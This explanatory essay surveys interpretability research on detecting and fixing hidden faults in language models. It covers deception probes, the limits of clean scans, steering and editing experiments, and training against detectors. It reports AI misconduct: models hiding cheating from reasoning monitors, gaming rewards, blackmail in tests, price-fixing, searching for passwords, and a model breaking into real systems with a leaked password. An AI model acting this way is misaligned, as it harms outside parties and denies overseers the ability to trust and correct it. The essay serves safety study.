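A third commenter argued that a nearly aligned model will either help its developers align its successor or pretend to, so they need to know only whether deception is high and rising or low and falling. This would be much easier than making a complete inventory of the model, but it would still require a measure of deception that works on models trying to hide it. Some probes look promising, and one commenter mentioned a detector of strategic deception with an accuracy of 95–99%. Nanda replied that he would be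 shocked if probes got past 99% on unfamiliar material and new generations of models. A probe also has to look for the right thing, since a detector of malice might find nothing in a model that harmed people for what it believed was their own good.

### What a clean scan is worth

Some invented figures show why absence is so hard to establish. Imagine 10,000 models, of which 10%, or 1,000, have a hidden fault. A scan misses 5% of the faults and gives false alarms on 1% of the sound models. It therefore passes 50 faulty models and 8,910 sound ones. The chance that a model with a clean scan is faulty is

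50 / (50 + 8,910) ≈ 0.6%

A developer might be content with that. Now suppose that half of the faults are of a kind that the scan cannot register at all. It passes all 500 of those models, and 25 of the other 500, so the chance becomes

525 / (525 + 8,910) ≈ 5.6%

The clean result is now about ten times less reassuring, but the developer would see the same result in both cases. To know which figure applied, the developer would need to know what the scan could not detect.

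The blind spot weakens an alarm much less than it weakens a clean result. In the first case, the scan flags 950 faulty models and 90 sound ones, so about 91% of the flagged models are faulty. With the blind spot, the figure is still 84%. This fits Nanda's view that interpretability is better suited to showing that something is wrong than to showing that nothing is.

The developer could add a second, cruder test that misses 20% of faults and also has a 1% false alarm rate. If its misses are independent of the scan's, a model that passes both has about a 0.1% chance of being faulty, down from 0.6%. If the scan has the blind spot, the second test lowers the chance from 5.6% to about 1.2%. But if the second test has the same blind spot, the chance falls only from 5.6% to 5.4%.

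For this reason, Nanda wants several tests that fail in different ways. Interpretability can be useful without being more accurate than the other methods, as long as it catches some of what they miss. He suggests constantly running probes that take little compute, then using a more resource-intensive check when they detect something. Testers could also edit a model's written reasoning to include the conclusion that it is not being tested, or question many copies of the model separately and look for inconsistencies.

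Real tests are seldom as independent as those in the invented example. If a staged scenario is unconvincing, a faulty model may behave well and show no sign of the fault in its activations, so a behavioural test and a scan both miss it for the same reason.

### The rare cases

Nanda mostly doubts the tools, while Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott question the aim in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. An explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long, which is less than a kilobyte, or about a billionth of the size. If a paragraph could capture everything the model did, the model would not have needed to be so large. So the explanation must leave things out, and it will tend to leave out the rare cases, where no simple rule gives the right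 answer and where the danger often lies.

Explanations of what happens inside a model have sometimes failed to carry over to new inputs. In 2021, researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron in BERT, an early language model, and found a compelling pattern. The pattern vanished when they tried a different set of sentences. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months identifying the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that were involved in one task. When the team slightly changed the format of the task, those parts accounted for less of the model's performance.

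This is a strong argument against relying on an explanation that is both complete and understandable to people. It is weaker against relying on a narrow explanation, because checking a model for deception may not require explaining everything else it does. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves favour looking for broad patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and then strengthening or suppressing them. This approach, which Hendrycks helped develop, is called representation engineering. But a single pattern for honesty is also a very short summary of a large model, and it too could fail in a rare case.

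In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Potts, a Stanford researcher in the field, responds to the general claim that explanations of complex systems must become too complex to use. He argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists are still trying to understand. Determinism guarantees that an explanation exists, but that explanation could still be too long to use. Potts is more persuasive when he lists cases where studying a network led to a better one, such as the improved methods of encoding word order that helped models handle very long texts.

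He thinks progress on safety so far has come mostly from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and sound software design, and he can't point to a success story for interpretability. He discusses the same update that made ChatGPT flatter users, which Goodfire hopes its tools could have debugged. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, traced the causes through informal analysis and fixed it by changing the later training and the standing instructions, without needing to find a circuit as far as the public knows.

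Potts wrote in August 2025 that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risk, he would rely on a massive amount of adversarial behavioural testing in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability to prepare for when behavioural tests begin to fail, which he thinks is inevitable. AISI's results suggest that point is getting closer.

### Naming neurons and predicting behaviour

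*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Cammarata in October 2026, is much more hopeful. It argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition, and that most neurons in modern models can be understood as they are. Cammarata works at Goodfire and earlier helped develop methods for studying single neurons at OpenAI. He reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each direction, or "pole", separately. About 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and he and his colleagues did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In a project he started at OpenAI in 2023, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

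Cammarata argues that much of what looks like unrelated jobs is a single job that has grown. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If he is right, one of Nanda's objections is much weaker, and researchers can study the network itself without the errors that autoencoders introduce. Cammarata cautions that the 90% figure depends on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one job. He kept a number in the essay partly because early readers felt lost without one.

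The essay caused great excitement and some irritation. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) collects the main replies, summarizing reporting by MIT Technology Review. Potts called the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical work on AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the essay interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

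90% and 0.01% could both be reasonable figures, because they need not measure the same thing. Cammarata's figure is for neurons that somebody can describe, usually by looking at what activates them. A model's behavior depends on how later layers use those activations. Suppose a neuron responds to any mention of the model being shut down. It might contribute to a polite acknowledgement or to an attempt to prevent the shutdown, and the description of the neuron would be the same in both cases.

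Cammarata gives a real example of an incomplete label. A neuron for the *Titanic* also seemed to have unrelated functions, but often it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The labelling tool missed this because it considered only the preceding text.

Combinations of neurons make prediction harder still. Labelling a thousand neurons takes a thousand labels, but those neurons form 499,500 pairs and far more groups of three or four. A rare and dangerous behaviour could depend on a combination that nobody has examined, even if every neuron in it has an accurate label. A better test of understanding would be to give people the labels and ask them to predict what the model will do in a situation they haven't seen. Cammarata acknowledges that how much combinations matter is still an open question, and says his news is not a full solution.

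### A judgement of low risk

While these disputes continue, companies have to decide whether their models are safe enough to use. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", a change that the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It then argues that severe hidden misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder kinds. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

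In October, the evaluation group METR published an outside assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove passages, and removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had rated it, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. That reason will carry less weight with each more capable model, and the reviewers had not established that the models were aligned. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think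 its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

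## Once a fault has been found, can it be fixed?

Amodei, the field's best-known advocate, compares interpretability to an MRI. A doctor scans the patient, prescribes a drug for whatever the scan shows, then scans again to see how the treatment is going. Interpretability provides both scans and alignment training is the drug, so in his comparison even perfect interpretability would not fix a fault by itself.

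Some researchers hope for more. If a scan shows exactly where a fault is, perhaps they can operate on that spot.

### Editing the spot where a model stores a fact

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on facts, which are much simpler than a bad motive. Using 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a language model that was small even then, they asked whether they could work out where to change a fact from where the model stored it.

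To locate a fact, they used a method called causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model gave Seattle a probability of about 92%. When the researchers added random noise to the numbers representing "The Space Needle", the probability fell to about 0.1%. They then ran the noisy sentence again, but pasted in the original activations at a few neighbouring layers. The score for those layers was

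tracing effect = *p*(Seattle, noisy, layers restored) − *p*(Seattle, noisy)

A large effect means those layers carry information about the fact. To change the fact, the researchers mainly used ROME, an existing technique that alters the weights of one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer.

Locating a fact by tracing did little to predict where an edit would work best. At the layer ROME normally uses, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing did predict success to some degree when the editing task was redesigned to resemble tracing as closely as possible, but always editing an early-to-middle layer would still have worked better.

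The edits worked very well at almost any layer, which is good news for someone who only wants a different answer. But if an edit can succeed in a place where the fact did not seem to be, its success is poor evidence that it removed the original. It would matter a great deal if a motive survived an edit in this way, though it hardly matters for the location of the Space Needle.

### Reading an error without being able to correct it

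More recent experiments change a model's activations while it runs. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 400 medical cases, 144 of which involved a hazard such as a drug interaction or a risk of suicide. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, detected only 65 of the hazards, yet a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with a score of 0.982, where chance is 0.5. The researchers tried to use this internal information to correct the model's answers. They also tested a second model, built to route its computation through named medical concepts.

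| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct warnings lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing named concepts (second model) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Raising sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patching activations at one layer | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Steering from "missed" towards "caught" | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Only the last method did clearly more good than harm, and it left three quarters of the errors uncorrected. Choosing the named concepts at random worked about as well as choosing them deliberately.

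Two details make the result less damning than it looks. Intervening on the autoencoder features changed no answers, even at double strength, so the intervention may have been too weak to test anything. The probe's task was also easier than its score suggests, because doctors had invented 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while most of the harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that could only tell invented cases from real ones would score about 0.83.

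Other experiments from 2026 had similar results, though. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) used a probe to detect a model's hallucinations (confident false statements), but steering along the probe's direction corrected none of them. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), subtracting an "error" direction improved accuracy by at most 4%, and subtracting more of it made the smaller model 6% worse.

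The likely explanation is that a probe finds a pattern that accompanies an error but may not cause it. Changing the pattern may therefore leave the error in place.

Changing the activations a probe reads can sometimes correct a model's answer. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models a list of nouns, each paired with an action, followed by distracting text, then asked for the action paired with one noun. When a model answered wrongly, a probe could often still read the right action from its activations. Steering from the model's answer towards the probe's answer raised accuracy on all eight models, by an average of about 17 percentage points, but it also made between 3% and 36% of the previously right answers wrong. On one model, even steering towards the known correct answer repaired only 18% of the failures, so the layer where the information could be read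 had little effect on the model's answer.

This was one artificial task, and the team's method worked much less well on several smaller models. Still, the result shows that researchers can sometimes correct a fault that a probe detects. They have to test whether the correction works for each fault separately.

A detector can also be useful even if the model isn't repaired. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), another study of medical errors, found that its probe could help identify doubtful answers to withhold after the model had produced them. A hospital could then pass those cases to a doctor.

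### The bridge

Golden Gate Claude, from May 2024, is the most famous demonstration that steering works. When a user asked how to spend ten dollars, the model's answer was to drive across the Golden Gate Bridge and pay the toll.

This clearly showed that the bridge feature affected the model's behaviour. But the researchers had applied the same push to every sentence, rather than giving Claude a better knowledge of bridges or a liking for them that it could set aside when someone asked about something else. A safety team usually wants a more selective change, such as making a model refuse to help with a biological weapon while still helping with biology homework.

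There are also easier ways to change what a model talks about. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on two small Google models. Asking for the desired concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). Sparse autoencoders were not competitive. Prompting is of limited use against a model that is inclined to disobey, so the comparison doesn't establish which method is best for safety. Still, a demonstration of steering should include a prompt as a baseline.

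The case for steering is strongest when the target is a broad trait. In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott report that representation engineering has made models more honest and more resistant to attack, made them unlearn dangerous concepts, and edited their values. They point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the overall pattern matters more than any single component. On this view, researchers can make a model safer without mapping its circuits.

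That may well be right about traits. But the attempt to subtract an "error" direction, which used a method from representation engineering, mostly failed, perhaps because being wrong is not a trait. A model can be wrong in many ways, and there may be no single opposite direction that leads to correct reasoning.

### Diagnosis by features, cure by training

OpenAI researchers have used interpretability to both diagnose and reduce a fault called *emergent misalignment*. Other researchers had found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure computer code, could make it malicious in unrelated conversations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model's activations before and after such training. Several features had become more active, the most important being a "toxic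 persona" feature that, in ordinary text, responded to the speech of morally dubious characters. A normal model misbehaved when steered towards this feature, and steering away from it improved a misaligned model's behaviour.

The diagnosis is that the model had learned to play a kind of character, which explains why training it on code changed its behavior well beyond coding. The feature could also predict which models would turn out misaligned.

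The most practical fix was more training, and a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour. Interpretability explained the fault and could help to check the result, but someone who had only read the model's nasty answers could have tried the same fix. The fault was also recent and artificial, so faults that a model has learned over months may be harder to fix.

Developers often have to try to fix a fault before they understand it. When Anthropic assessed Claude 4 during training, it found that the model sometimes chose blackmail and other extreme actions in invented dilemmas. The company could see that its safety training needed to improve, but at first it did not know what was causing the behaviour.

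Sometimes the best fix is to undo the training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding too many caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. The signs were in the model's written work, which anyone could read. Anthropic went back to a copy saved before this began and changed the training tasks.

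Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using interpretability during training, so that a model never learns the fault. It calls this "intentional design". In its example, a model trained on sums worked out in the voice of a pirate gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate all the time. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to estimate which features each training example would strengthen, and wants developers to choose which of them the model learns, so that it picks up the arithmetic without the pirate voice. Eventually another AI model, working from written principles, could make that choice for every example.

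Deleting the pirate features from each update does not work, because the model learns the same thing another way. Goodfire has developed methods that it says avoid this, but so far they shape only fairly simple behaviour, and it concedes that a developer could deal with the pirate behaviour by ordinary means. The idea is attractive because current training gives developers so little control over what a model learns from an example. It also depends on interpretability being good enough to label correctly what the model is learning, and that problem remains unsolved.

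### Training a model against its own detector

Suppose a probe detects deception fairly well, and developers try to remove the deception by penalising the model during training whenever the probe responds. The model can avoid the penalty either by no longer deceiving or by changing whatever the probe measures while continuing to deceive. Training rewards both equally. As Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022), "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

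Amodei takes the same danger seriously in the eighth footnote of his essay. Machine learning researchers normally hold back a *test set*, examples that the model never trains on, because a good score on familiar examples proves little. Amodei wants interpretability to serve as the test set for alignment, so he thinks developers should be very hesitant to train a production model directly on the output of interpretability tools. They should also avoid consulting those tools too often during a training run, because every change they make in response leaks a little information about the test.

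A small calculation shows why the slower leak matters. Say that each round of retraining has a 20% chance of removing a fault and a 5% chance of merely hiding it from the scan, and otherwise leaves it visible. A developer who retrains until the scan is clean will end up with a hidden fault

5 / (20 + 5) = 20%

of the time. Patience doesn't help, because the developer stops at the first clean scan, whichever way it came about.

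Google has published an example from a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for cheating on tasks was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating cases in which the model didn't mention its cheating rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before.

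This case concerns written reasoning. It may be harder for a model to disguise its activations than to leave out a few words, but Google's figures can't show whether it is. They do show that the problem can arise by mistake. Anthropic found that faulty settings had also caused a fraction of its own runs to train on written reasoning. In April 2026 it froze all changes to its production training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system.

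Goodfire accepts that the naive version fails, but thinks people have given up too soon. To reduce hallucinations, it ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, which training did not alter, and used the probe's output as a reward, so the model being trained could not earn the reward by rearranging the activations the probe read. Goodfire reports that this kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

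That is encouraging evidence against a blanket ban. But hallucination is unusually easy to check, because researchers can compare a statement with the facts without using the probe. If a model had a concealed motive, the probe might be their only evidence of it. Goodfire also suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. It admits that this is hypothetical, and that tools built on the same assumptions about how models work could share weaknesses.

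### A fault already on record

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

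On 31 August Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to poor security and partly to two tendencies in the models. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that it should stop. The other was recklessness in pursuing a narrow task. The company had described milder forms of both in earlier system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models.

Those earlier findings relied heavily on watching what models did. Anthropic gives the example of Claude Fable 5, which talked itself into price-fixing during a business evaluation after calling the practice unethical. Mythos Preview had used low-level access to running programs to search for users' passwords. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, also reports that one of that model's most striking reckless acts appeared in behavioural tests.

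The follow-up investigation did use interpretability. At 234 steps, Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated. At 44 of these, natural language autoencoders produced descriptions suggesting that the surroundings were real. Anthropic called this weak evidence because the tool can invent things. In a simpler and more informative experiment, investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time.

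Anthropic never found a single root cause for the biased reasoning, but it did find a treatment that helps. Some training tasks are impossible by design and reward the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic gave a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 more of these and similar tasks, and its average score on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5 scored 4.1. Newer models also do better. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so in nearly a third.

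The fix has not solved every problem. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, such as Claude bypassing a restriction to reach data behind a fee. The company considered these cases much less severe, with minimal real-world effects.

### What a repair leaves open

Even a developer who could read and rewrite any of a model's traits would have to decide which values the model ought to have. A method for editing values doesn't determine that choice, and people disagree about it for reasons unrelated to neural networks.

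People could still misuse a repaired model. A model that does what a criminal asks may have no internal fault to find. Developers can train it to refuse, but Amodei notes that when a company releases a model's weights, users can remove the safeguards. Interpretability tools can also be used to strengthen a fault, as the OpenAI researchers showed when they turned the toxic persona up before turning it down.

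Someone then has to act on a bad finding. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without early tasks that taught models to accept failure. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the range the company had seen before, and employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving those tasks out a mistake. It had also found that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms.

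Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that knowing a moderately capable AI is planning to kill us does not tell us how to build a more capable one that isn't. He added that if one company refused to run such a system, another could destroy the world with its own a couple of years later.

Amodei's essay offers a reply to the second part of this. He doubts that companies would slow down, even within democratic countries, and compares trying to slow them to stopping a freight train with a toe. But he thinks truly compelling evidence of danger would make a slowdown "just barely possible", and he looks mainly to interpretability for that evidence. Clear evidence of a model plotting against its makers might persuade people who have not been persuaded by theoretical arguments. They would still lack a safe design, which was Yudkowsky's first point.

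The incidents of 2026 led Anthropic to pause its higher-risk training tasks for several weeks, and led some of its senior leaders to sign a letter calling for greater coordination on the pace of AI development. A record of what the models had done to real systems prompted both steps, and the evidence from inside the models came afterwards.
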